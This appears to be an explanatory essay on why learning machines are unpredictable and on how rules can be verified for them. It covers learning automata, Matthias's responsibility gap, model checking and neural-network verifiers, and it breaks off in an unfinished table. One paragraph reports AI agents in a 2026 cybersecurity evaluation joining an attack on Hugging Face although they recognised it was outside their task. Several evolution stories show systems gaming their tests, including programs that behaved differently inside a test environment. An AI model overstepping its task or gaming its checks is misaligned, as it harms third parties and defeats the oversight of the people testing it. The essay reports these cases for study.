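# Filtering actions and making decisions transparent: two answers to the unpredictability of learning machines

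## Learning machines and the rules they are given

A learning machine's behaviour comes partly from training or experience, and only partly from instructions that a programmer wrote. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), a philosophical article on who should answer for what such machines do, Matthias gave the example of lift systems that analyse the traffic in a building and adjust themselves to keep waiting times short. He imagined a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, where a conference occupies floor 34 for a week. The control software should learn from the traffic to leave idle lifts at that floor, and to stop doing so when the conference ends, although no programmer wrote an instruction about floor 34.

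Suppose the owner of the tower rules that nobody who calls a lift may wait longer than ten minutes. (In another of Matthias's examples, an executive waits half an hour for an adaptive lift and misses a meeting.) The lifts learn to reduce the average wait, and they can do that while still making some callers wait longer than the rule allows. In the conference week, the arrangement with the lowest average might well leave a lone caller on floor 80 waiting for fifteen minutes. The owner would like to know before that week begins whether the lifts will keep to the rule.

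### The learning automaton

The simplest machines of this sort are small enough to write down in full. IEEE's topic page *Learning automata* traces them to mathematical psychology and to Soviet cybernetics in the 1960s, where Tsetlin and his colleagues modelled how something might adapt to unknown surroundings. Tsetlin's automata were deterministic, so each response from their surroundings changed their state in a fixed way. Later machines chose at random and adjusted the odds. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, gave these machines the name still used, in place of the earlier "variable-structure stochastic automata".

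Narendra and Thathachar explain the learning automaton by comparing it to a student with an unreliable teacher. The student has a question and a fixed set of possible answers. The teacher replies "right" or "wrong" to whichever answer the student picks, and any answer can draw either reply, but the correct answer draws "wrong" least often. The automaton holds a probability for each of its possible actions, all equal at the start. It picks an action at random according to those probabilities, receives a reward or a penalty, changes the probabilities in response, and picks again.

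What remains is to say how the probabilities change. A widely studied recipe is the *linear reward-inaction* scheme. Write $p_i$ for the probability of action $i$, and let $a$ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If the automaton takes action $i$ and receives a reward, then

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + a(1 - p_i), \qquad p_j \leftarrow (1 - a)\,p_j \quad \text{for every other action } j.$$

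After a penalty, the probabilities stay the same, hence "inaction". After a reward, the other actions, whose probabilities total $1 - p_i$, each lose the same fraction $a$ of their probability. Action $i$ gains the total they lose, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

If two actions each start with a probability of 0.5 and $a = 0.1$, one reward for the first action changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, and a second reward changes them to 0.595 and 0.405. After ten consecutive rewards for the first action, the other action's probability is $0.5 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.17.

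At that point the automaton tries the second action on about one turn in six. Ten more rewards for the first would bring that down to about one turn in sixteen. This is the right change if the first action really is better, but ten rewards in a row can also be luck. If the second action is better, the automaton has fewer and fewer chances to learn this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports that the scheme always ends up choosing a single action with certainty, and that this action is not always the right one. A small enough $a$ makes settling on the wrong action as unlikely as one likes, but it also slows learning. With $a = 0.01$, ten rewards for the first action would leave the probability of the second at 0.45, hardly below where it started.

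Narendra and Thathachar corrected engineers' early reports that the scheme was optimal, meaning that it was sure to settle in the long run on the action with the fewest penalties. It is only "ε-optimal", which means that a designer who chooses a small enough $a$ can bring the expected rate of penalties as close to the best possible rate as desired, but can never make the best action certain. They also point out that when the surroundings change slowly, a scheme of this type tends to lock on to one action and lose its ability to switch. A lift that had locked on to floor 34, for example, would keep waiting there after the conference had ended. A related scheme, *linear reward-penalty*, raises an action's probability after a reward and also lowers it after a penalty. It never locks on, but it is guaranteed only to do better than an automaton that chooses purely at random.

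### The wider sense of the term

Thirty years later, Matthias used the term "learning automata" for machines whose rules of action can change while they run, as a result of the machine's own operation. This meaning was much broader than a list of probabilities, and he sorted such machines into four families.

Symbolic systems hold facts and rules in a formal language and learn by adding new ones. The older "expert systems" for diagnosing diseases or finding engine faults work this way, and a person can read and correct what they contain. Neural networks hold numbers, called weights, on the connections between many simple units. During training, the network is shown examples and its weights are adjusted a little at a time until it produces the desired outputs. The finished network contains no list of what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself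 according to the results. Matthias groups this method with neural networks because designers usually build it on them.

Genetic algorithms work on a population of candidate solutions. To find a way through a maze, the programmer starts with many random strings of "left" and "right". The program discards the strings that run into walls too often and recombines the more successful ones. After enough rounds, some string leads to the exit, though not necessarily by the shortest route. In genetic programming, the candidates are themselves programs. Matthias's last family, autonomous agents, is more a setting for learning than a way of learning. It includes programs and robots that act without supervision, from web crawlers to computer-driven vacuum cleaners and robot pets.

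This stretches the term a long way. A learning automaton in the strict sense holds everything it has learned in one short row of numbers, and mathematicians have proved theorems about the values those numbers will end up with. Calling a neural network a learning automaton does not make those theorems apply to it. Still, many philosophers adopted the wide usage. Santoni de Sio (2021), for instance, takes up Matthias's problem in Matthias's words. From here on, "learning automaton" has the wide sense, and "learning system" is the everyday term for any machine whose behaviour is partly the result of training or experience.

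Some learning systems finish learning before they are used. A network that reads X-rays, for example, may go into service with its weights frozen. Others, like the lifts, keep learning while in use, and Matthias points out that these have no separate training and working phases. They learn by trial and error where mistakes have consequences. Both kinds count as learning systems here because no programmer wrote out their behaviour.

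### Machine ethics and its two approaches

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines comply with moral or legal norms. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a May 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Fisher, List and colleagues explain why engineers came to need this field. Engineers used to keep automatic machines safe either by running them in closed-off spaces, as with automated trains and factory arms, or by making them too weak to do much damage, as with robotic floor cleaners. A driverless car shares the road with people and can kill them, so neither precaution is available.

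Researchers usually distinguish two ways of giving a machine norms. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) traces the distinction to Wallach, Allen and Smit. In a *top-down* approach, people choose the rules and write them into the machine. In a *bottom-up* approach, the machine uses examples or feedback to learn to tell right from wrong, without any one ethical theory to guide it. Fisher and colleagues call these the constraint-based approach and the training approach, which are perhaps more helpful names.

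Charisi and colleagues give an example of each. In the top-down example, Dennis and others built a controller around a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each available action with the principles it would violate, and the controller picks the action that is least bad under the ranking. In the bottom-up example, Anderson and Anderson gave a program a collection of dilemmas, each pairing a more ethical action with a less ethical one. Whole numbers described the actions by features like harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, positive where the feature was present and negative where it was absent. From these dilemmas the program derived a general principle for preferring one action to another. Learned norms can therefore be readable, although they generally would not be if a neural network replaced the Andersons' logic-based method.

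According to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), the top-down approach assumes that people already know enough about the matter and only have to translate that knowledge into a program, while the bottom-up approach assumes a sufficient supply of correctly labelled examples. Either assumption can be wrong. Moral rules are often vague and conflict with one another, and Fisher and colleagues judge that nobody has a complete formal statement of common-sense morality. Even a rule as plain as the ten-minute limit needs interpreting before a computer can apply it. Someone has to decide whether the clock starts when the caller presses the button or when the caller arrives at a landing where someone else has already pressed it, and what to do if the caller gives up and takes the stairs. Charisi and colleagues write more generally that a machine can represent an abstract term only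 in a reduced form, with one, preferably clear, interpretation.

Training avoids the need for a finished theory, but Fisher and colleagues list its drawbacks too. It is slow and error-prone, and engineers may have to repeat it for each new system. Someone must also supply the right answers for the examples, and moral philosophers disagree about those. A system trained this way may be unable to explain why its action was moral.

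Charisi and colleagues describe a hybrid approach in which the machine starts from given rules or values and then modifies them. The lifts in the tower combine learning and rules in a different way, which matters more for what follows. They learn their behaviour, but the rule comes from people and stays as they wrote it. Trying to teach the lifts the rule by counting every wait over ten minutes as a penalty would only change the probability of such waits, and under the reward-inaction scheme it would not do even that.

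### Rule, compliance, verification

A *rule* is a requirement stated beforehand, such as that no wait may exceed ten minutes. *Compliance* means that the system's behaviour stays within the rule. *Verification* means showing, by proof or by testing, that the system meets the requirement.

Systems often comply with a rule without anyone having verified that they will. The lifts might go a year without a long wait because the building was half empty, and the owner would have learned little about waits during the conference week. People can also verify the wrong thing. Matthias allows that a mathematician might prove that a lift's learning algorithm will eventually reach the lowest possible average wait. That proof would not show that the lift will obey the ten-minute rule, since a low average is compatible with an occasional very long wait.

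Charisi and colleagues compare machines with people to explain why compliance needs to be verified. A person can have their own motives for behaving well, whereas the reasons for a machine to behave well come from its designers, its users and the regulators. Each of these groups needs assurance that the machine does what they require. For example, a regulator has to decide whether to allow a driverless car on the road before the car has driven there.

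How far verification can go depends a good deal on how the machine got its norms. If people have written the moral reasoning down in symbols, Fisher and colleagues think *formal verification* is possible, at least in principle, meaning a mathematical proof that the reasoning works as intended. Charisi and colleagues add that the ethical theory in such a system doesn't change during use, so a check made before deployment remains valid afterwards. For trained systems, Fisher and colleagues can recommend only that training ideally end before deployment and that someone then test the behaviour. They note that regulators had not yet settled what makes an autonomous system "safe to deploy".

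All of this assumes a requirement definite enough to check. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that many well-known ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, so it is hard to verify a machine by checking whether it finds the correct one. They look instead for general properties that a machine's ethical reasoning ought to have. A ten-minute limit and many legal rules are easier to check, because people can agree on what counts as breaking them even when they disagree about whether they are good rules.

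People give a learning system fixed rules, but its behaviour depends on what it has learned, so it is hard to show in advance that it will comply. One answer is *filtering*, in which a component outside the learning system examines each proposed action and permits, blocks or replaces it. The other is *transparency*, which means making it possible for a given person to find out how and why the system decided as it did.

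## In what sense a learning machine is unpredictable

When people call a learning machine unpredictable, they may mean that it chooses at random, that it changes after release, that nobody can read what it has learned, that it will operate in surroundings nobody foresaw, or that it may satisfy its objective in a way nobody intended. One way to tell these problems apart is to ask what programmers still could not predict if they had full access to the code, including everything the machine has learned so far, and unlimited time to study it.

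### Five meanings of "unpredictable"

The learning automaton shows what random choice can do. Suppose that action A earns a reward nine times in ten and action B eight times in ten, and that both start with a probability of 0.5. An early run of luck for B can leave the automaton locked on to B for good. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, worked out a minimum for the probability of this under the linear reward-inaction scheme with a constant $a$. If $x$ is the starting probability of the better action and $p_B$ is the chance that the worse one earns a reward when tried, then

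$$\text{probability of settling on the worse action} \;\ge\; (1-x)^{1/(p_B\,a)}.$$

With $a = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 1 in 5,800. This is only a lower bound, and the actual probability, calculated from the update rule, is a little under one in four. With $a = 0.01$, it drops below 1 in 100,000.

Lamberton and colleagues also showed that the automaton is sure to find the better action if $a$ shrinks at the right pace, for instance to $1/(n+1)$ on turn $n$. But at that pace, a reward after a thousand turns closes only about a thousandth of the gap between an action's probability and 1. The proof also assumes that the chances of reward never change. A lift that had learned this way for a year would hardly react to a conference.

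So with a constant $a$ of 0.1, the programmers can predict that nearly a quarter of such automata will end up on the worse action, but not which ones. Whether unlimited time would help them depends on where the random numbers come from. Many programs compute their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, using a formula, and anyone who has the seed can work out every number in advance. If the numbers come from a physical source such as electrical noise, the programmers can't predict them by studying the code. The rewards also come from outside the code, so even with the seed, the programmers couldn't predict part of B's lucky run.

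Learning after release lets a machine's surroundings have a lasting effect on it. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and steers around ground that resembles the difficult stretches. One day it drives into a hole. Its programmer can truthfully say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the fatal decision drew on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars. But the procedure for storing and comparing pictures never changed. Programmers with unlimited time could work out what the vehicle would do after any given sequence of pictures, though they could not know which sequence it would record on Mars. For them, learning after release adds no separate obstacle to prediction.

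Then there is the learned function that nobody can read. As Matthias points out, people can find out what a neural network has learned only by feeding it test patterns and watching what comes out. The idealised programmers would not need to read the weights, though. They could run a copy of the finished network on every possible input and write down the results. This shows how much work "unlimited time" is doing. Even for black-and-white pictures only 100 dots wide and 100 dots high, the number of possible inputs has more than 3,000 digits. Illegibility therefore disappears in the thought experiment and remains a serious obstacle everywhere else. (For programs that may run for ever there are also limits of proof that no amount of time removes.)

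Unforeseen surroundings are a separate source of unpredictability, because the code of a lift contains nothing about who will book floor 34 for a conference. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (Vallor and Bekey, 2017) lists some of the things a driverless car may meet on the road, such as loose dogs, fallen trees, wandering deer, and drivers who are drunk or half asleep. Nobody could learn when the deer will come by studying the car's software, however long they spent on it. Machines that don't learn have this problem too, since a lift with a fixed program faces the same conference. But the programmers of the fixed lift can say in advance how it will respond to a given pattern of calls, whereas the response of a learning lift also depends on the traffic it has met since its installation.

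Finally, a machine can meet its stated objective exactly and still not do what people wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs, describes such a case with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by genetic programming. GenProg produces many variants of a program and breeds from those that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order.

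The empty list was predictable in principle, since with unlimited time the researchers could have run the whole process in advance. The mistake was in their request. They knew that the output should contain the numbers that went in, but they had not written this requirement down, so it was nowhere in the code. Even a perfect forecast would have helped only if someone had looked at it and noticed that something was wrong.

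For the idealised programmers, then, two obstacles survive: truly random choice and surroundings nobody foresaw. Real programmers face all five.

### Turing's answer to Lovelace

The dispute over whether a machine can surprise its makers is older than neural networks. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In 1950 Alan Turing discussed her remark and a variant of it, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry and made a wrong assumption. He thought people who believe machines cannot surprise us assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

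Turing expected critics to reply that the surprise was his own doing and no credit to the machine. They have a point here, because he was surprised only because he had not finished the calculations, and more time would have let him finish them. His surprises therefore show that a person can write a program without knowing what it will do, but not that anything about a machine is unpredictable in principle.

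He also gave a harder case, a small program he had put on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, though anyone with the program could find it by running the program. Of learning machines he wrote that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, but still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. This view is more moderate than the one Matthias took half a century later.

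### Surprises on record

Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as any outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. Whether an outcome is surprising therefore depends on what the experimenter knew at the time, and they warn that outcomes often look obvious afterwards. They chose 32 stories from 90 submissions as a sort of "greatest hits", so the collection is good evidence that competent people encounter such surprises, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

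Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and this produced some tall towers that scored well while standing still. He then scored creatures by the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Krcah had deliberately closed the first loophole, but the second surprised him too.

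In another story, Ofria was studying how small self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test. Back in the main population, they copied faster than their parents.

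Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because a mutant that used its faster method only half the time had an even chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation acted outside it and took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that agents joined in even though they had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was not part of their assigned task.

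### Matthias's argument

Matthias thought that the unpredictability of learning machines undermines the usual way of deciding who is responsible for what a machine does. On his account, a manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by providing a manual that describes how the machine will react. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Even a candle comes with an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

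Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own reactions while it runs. The argument from there has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it.
2. Control over a machine requires the ability to predict what it will do and to choose a course of action accordingly.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do.
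4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias accepts that there have always been accidents for which nobody is to blame. If a Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician on Earth is steering it by radio, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, society treats the loss as bad luck and shares the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common. He thinks society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face what he calls a *responsibility gap*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (April 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, whose users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what the agents do, and concludes that it is hard to blame any one individual.

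### Responsibility without control

*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006), the best-known early reply, denies the first premise. Parents who fail to educate or supervise a child properly may be liable for damage the child does, although no clear causal chain leads back to them. Similar rules apply to pet owners, and to factory owners when their workers cause damage. Producers are liable for their goods on a still looser basis, roughly that whoever takes the profit should also bear the losses. Legal reasoning in these cases starts with which kinds of damage society can tolerate and how to share out the compensation, rather than with who was in control. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that the gap affects only moral responsibility, and that courts can bridge it with concepts they already have.

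Rules of liability can settle who pays for a loss caused by a lift, but they do much less for someone who wants to know who was at fault. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) report a common criticism of such arrangements, that compensation leaves a "retribution gap" between the wish to blame someone and the absence of anyone who seems to deserve it. Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, which made his conclusion broader than his argument could support.

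The law also relies on prediction to some extent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. It adds that regulators can still hold firms accountable for their autonomous systems.

### Control without exact prediction

A simpler objection to the second premise is that people can be responsible for outcomes they cannot predict. Someone who drops a brick from a roof into a busy street is responsible for the result, even though they cannot predict whom it will hit. Taddeo and Blanchard apply this idea to autonomous machines. In what they call a "moral gambit", people who deploy a machine knowing that it may go wrong take responsibility for the result in advance.

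Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone responsible. A traveller knows that muggers exist and that planes crash, but is not responsible for falling victim to either after taking due care. They are right that knowledge alone is not enough, but the owner of a machine is in a different position from the traveller. The traveller mostly bears the risk personally, whereas the owner of the lifts exposes other people to a risk for the owner's own benefit, and the machine, unlike a mugger, cannot be held responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's own proposal makes the user answerable from the start, because a machine cannot recognise other people's rights or suffer punishment for violating them, and so has no freedom of its own to act. It acts on freedom lent by its user, who takes on the responsibility along with it.

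People can also predict a machine's behaviour in the aggregate when they cannot predict it case by case. The owner might know that one wait in ten thousand will exceed ten minutes without knowing which passenger will have it. Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still happen, so the figure does not help in deciding who is responsible.

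Yet Matthias relies on aggregate knowledge himself. In one of his examples, the designers of a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias excuses the programmer provided that the limitations are clearly known beforehand, because society has then chosen to use a risky technology for its benefits. But if known error rates can excuse a programmer, someone can also be held responsible for choosing those rates. That responsibility doesn't require anyone to have foreseen a particular patient's false alarm, which the rates would not have made possible.

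How low the rate must be is a further question. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that below some tolerable level of risk, the remaining harms are accidents for which nobody is responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is no less responsible for a wrong they do commit. But the comparison holds only if there was a wrong, which is in dispute when a well-tested machine fails.

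Aggregate prediction also has weaknesses. Marino and Tamburrini examine the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which studies when a learner can, with high probability, come within a small error of the right answer. Its guarantees assume that the training examples come from a fixed distribution and are correctly labeled. They also limit only how often the learner errs, so a rare error may still be disastrous. In practice, engineers more often test the trained system on examples it has not seen, but good results are weak evidence of reliability if those examples do not represent the conditions in which the machine will be used.

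### What "in principle" adds

Whether the third premise is true depends on which kind of unpredictability it refers to. If "in principle" means that even full access and unlimited time would not help, then only random choice and unforeseen surroundings make a machine unpredictable, and both can affect machines that never learn. Most of Matthias's evidence is about practical limits. Nobody can interpret the weights of a large network directly, and no human can supervise sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time.

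Replacing "in principle" with "in practice" makes the premise much more plausible, but it also changes the conclusion, because practical ignorance comes in degrees and the makers can reduce it. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Nobody could have predicted that collision, but a manufacturer who lets a robot change its gait to save power could ask, before selling it, whether some of the new gaits will be fast and what could happen when a fast robot is in a home with a small child. The designer of a lift that minimises the average wait can also foresee that some callers will wait a long time, though not that one of them will be an executive on floor 34.

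Vallor and Bekey ask who should be held responsible for a catastrophic error that programmers did not introduce, could not have *specifically* predicted, and could have prevented only by keeping the machine out of society. They answer, in part, that responsible makers will release a self-learning system only when its failure rate in controlled settings is markedly lower than that of the average human doing the same task. A maker who meets that standard can report which checks the machine passed and what risk remained, even though they may still be unable to predict what it will do on a given day.

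*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate that is still unsettled. "Fatalists" think the gap cannot be closed, "deflationists" think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty, and a range of constructive proposals falls in between. On either view, much depends on what the makers could have found out before release with the time and tools they had.

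## Checking a learning system against rules before it acts

The owner of the lifts would like to know before the conference begins that no caller will wait longer than ten minutes, whatever calls come in. A proof would establish this in advance, so nobody would have to wait fifteen minutes on floor 80 for a mistake to be discovered. Engineers can prove such guarantees for some systems, including a few that learn, but the proofs are hard to get, so it is natural to try testing first.

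### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that each call has the same small probability $p$ of ending in a wait over ten minutes, and that the calls are independent of one another. The probability that $n$ calls in a row all go well is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a clean record, set this probability equal to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

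If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a run of $n$ clean calls would occur less than one time in twenty, which is what "95% confidence" means here. A hundred clean calls are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Showing that fewer than one call in a million goes wrong takes about three million clean calls, or 300 days of testing if the tower handles 10,000 calls a day. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and the owner then needs 4.7 million calls to reach the same conclusion.

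The calculation also relies on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in the tower. Long waits come in clusters, because whatever delays one caller usually delays people on nearby floors. And 300 ordinary days don't include a conference. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) point out more generally in *Interrogating the Black Box* that tests and simulators can cover only what the developers thought of. Charisi and colleagues recommend generating test situations partly at random and refining them to cover a wide range of practical cases. The random variation helps a little, but someone still has to decide what can vary.

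All of this applies only to a machine that stays the same. If the lifts keep learning during the 300 days, the three million calls without a failure were handled by a long series of slightly different machines. The record still puts an upper bound on the average failure rate over that series, but not on the failure rate of the machine that will be running next week, which is the one the owner cares about. Stopping the learning and testing the fixed version would restore the guarantee, but the lifts could then no longer adapt to the conference.

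### Searching every state

In *model checking*, a program checks a formal requirement against every possible execution of a system, rather than a sample of them. Charisi and colleagues call this the most popular kind of formal verification. It requires a model of the system, made up of a finite set of states and the steps between them.

A lift that serves three floors, for example, has twelve possible states, since it can be at any of the floors with its door open or shut and its motor on or off. The rule is that the motor never runs while the door is open. The checker begins with the lift's starting state, lists every state the lift can reach from there in one step, then every state it can reach from those, and continues until it finds no new ones. If none of the listed states has the motor on and the door open, the lift can never break the rule, however long it runs and whichever buttons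 people press. Otherwise the checker prints the steps that lead to the violation, so the engineers can see what to repair. The proof applies only to the model, so it does not cover the real motor sticking in a way that the model leaves out.

Gordon (2000) mentions in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* a model checker that found a potentially disastrous error in a system for making buildings more resistant to earthquakes. The system would have made the vibrations worse.

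The number of states makes checking difficult. Sixteen of the small lifts have $12^{16}$ joint states, or about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$, and each additional lift multiplies that number by twelve. Researchers have found ways to avoid checking the states one at a time. Gordon cites a system with $10^{120}$ states that a team had checked by 1994, but says that many of these methods work only for certain systems and that few run without human help.

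### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon wanted agents that learn while in use and still follow their rules. The title of her paper refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. She considered this law too general to implement directly and replaced it with specific requirements that a program can check, such as "Never delete a user's file".

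Her main example is an expedition to another planet. A far rover collects samples and delivers them to a second rover, the go-between, which takes them to a lander. The lander sends data back to Earth. Each machine's plan is a *finite-state automaton*, a diagram of named states joined by arrows. The far rover is either collecting or delivering, the go-between is either receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving. A machine's state limits which actions it can take. Its next state depends on the action it takes and on the actions it observes the others taking. Combining the three plans gives $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ joint states.

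One requirement is that the go-between never delivers to the lander while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Gordon remarks that most readers could not tell from the diagrams whether the plans satisfy this requirement, even though the plans are small. She used a model checker to confirm that they do.

After landing, the machines adapt their plans by evolutionary learning, which here means making one small change at a time, such as adding or removing an arrow or changing the condition for following it. Each change could break the requirement, so one machine rechecks the plans every time. If the check fails, the machines have to try a different change or repair the plan.

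Some changes to a plan need no recheck. Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes "transmit" from its possible actions. Gordon proves that deleting an action preserves every requirement that held before. A plan permits a set of action sequences, and a requirement holds if every sequence in the set satisfies it. Deleting an action can only remove sequences, so those that remain still satisfy the requirement. The proof works for plans of any size and for any number of machines, but it does not show that the new plan is useful. A plan that permits nothing breaks no rule, just as GenProg's empty list contained no numbers out of order, and Gordon notes that the learner has to check for this separately.

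Adding an arrow can break a requirement, because the new arrow may lead to a forbidden action. Gordon also describes a change that looks harmless. In the original plans, if the lander transmits while the go-between is receiving, the lander moves to its receiving state. Suppose learning redirects this arrow so that the lander stays in its transmitting state instead. The following table shows one joint step before and after the change.

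| Machine | State | Action | Next state, original plans | Next state, changed plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far rover | collecting | deliver | delivering | delivering |
| Go-between | receiving | receive | delivering | delivering |
| Lander | transmitting | transmit | receiving | transmitting |

Under the original plans, the go-between becomes ready to deliver just as the lander becomes ready to receive. Under the changed plans, the go-between can only deliver, while the lander can transmit. If the lander transmits, the machines break the requirement. They can keep breaking it because the go-between stays in its delivering state while the lander transmits, and the lander stays in its transmitting state while the go-between delivers.

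Gordon proves that a redirection of this kind is always safe for a requirement that something never happens, if there is only one plan. Staying put gives a single machine no new actions, but the guarantee fails when three machines each have their own plan. A machine that stays where it is can then create a combination of states with the others that never occurred before. Checking each machine separately would miss this problem.

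For changes without a guarantee, Gordon developed faster ways to recheck the requirement. If it held before the change, any new violation must involve the changed arrow. The search can therefore start from the reachable joint states where that arrow begins, and follow the arrow before continuing as usual. In the example, the search would find the clash within two steps.

She measured the savings on randomly generated automata, not on the rovers. Three automata with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states. At that size, combining the plans and checking from scratch that something never happens took about 0.4 seconds on average, while the incremental method took less than 0.002 seconds.

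The largest speedup came with requirements that one event eventually follow another, for example that the lander eventually receive something after the far rover has delivered. When learning lets one more action trigger an existing arrow in a single joint plan, Gordon's quickest method makes only a few simple comparisons at that arrow. It took about six millionths of a second, nearly half a billion times faster than the full check, which took 48 minutes.

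This comparison overstates the quick method's advantage. The full check listed every violation, more than 12,500 in an average run, and spent extra time searching around them. The quick method only accepts a change or advises against it. It never accepts a change that breaks the requirement, but at this size half of its verdicts were false alarms. Gordon replies, reasonably, that the method is fast enough to test one change after another until it accepts one.

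The method depends on a small and readable plan. Its states have names like "transmitting", so a person can write a requirement about them, and each learning step changes a known part of the diagram, so the checker can start there. Even so, Gordon's method could not handle the tower's rule. It does not cover requirements with time limits, nor plans that involve probabilities, and she left both for later work. (She also mentions that a designer could simply block a forbidden action while the machine is running, but points out that nobody would then know whether the plan still works well without it.)

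### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no named states, and one step of training can change every weight in it, so a recheck can't start from a single changed transition. But a network with frozen weights is a mathematical function, and people can prove things about it.

In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by their weights, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Engineers call this rule a ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". A toy network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two such units and one output $y$ shows how a proof can go:

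$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 1-2x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1. A verifier can first calculate a range for each unit. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the requirement. The verifier then splits the inputs at $x = 0.5$. Below 0.5, $h_1$ is zero and $h_2$ is at most 1; above 0.5, $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is at most 1. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs, most of which testing would never cover.

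However, each unit is either on or off, so 100 units can produce up to $2^{100}$ cases, or about $10^{30}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this explosion as a major obstacle to verifying networks. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that reduced it. The solver searches for an input that violates the requirement, and if none exists, the requirement is proved. It deals with the weighted sums first and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the solver to look for regions where a network's classification is stable, explains that the solver can often disregard many of the units.

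The Reluplex solver was tested on a family of networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved safety properties of these networks and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Each tested network was still small, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers).

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses refined versions of the two steps in the toy example, bounding the outputs and then splitting the cases that remain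 unsettled. The table shows some of the networks in the 2026 competition.

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
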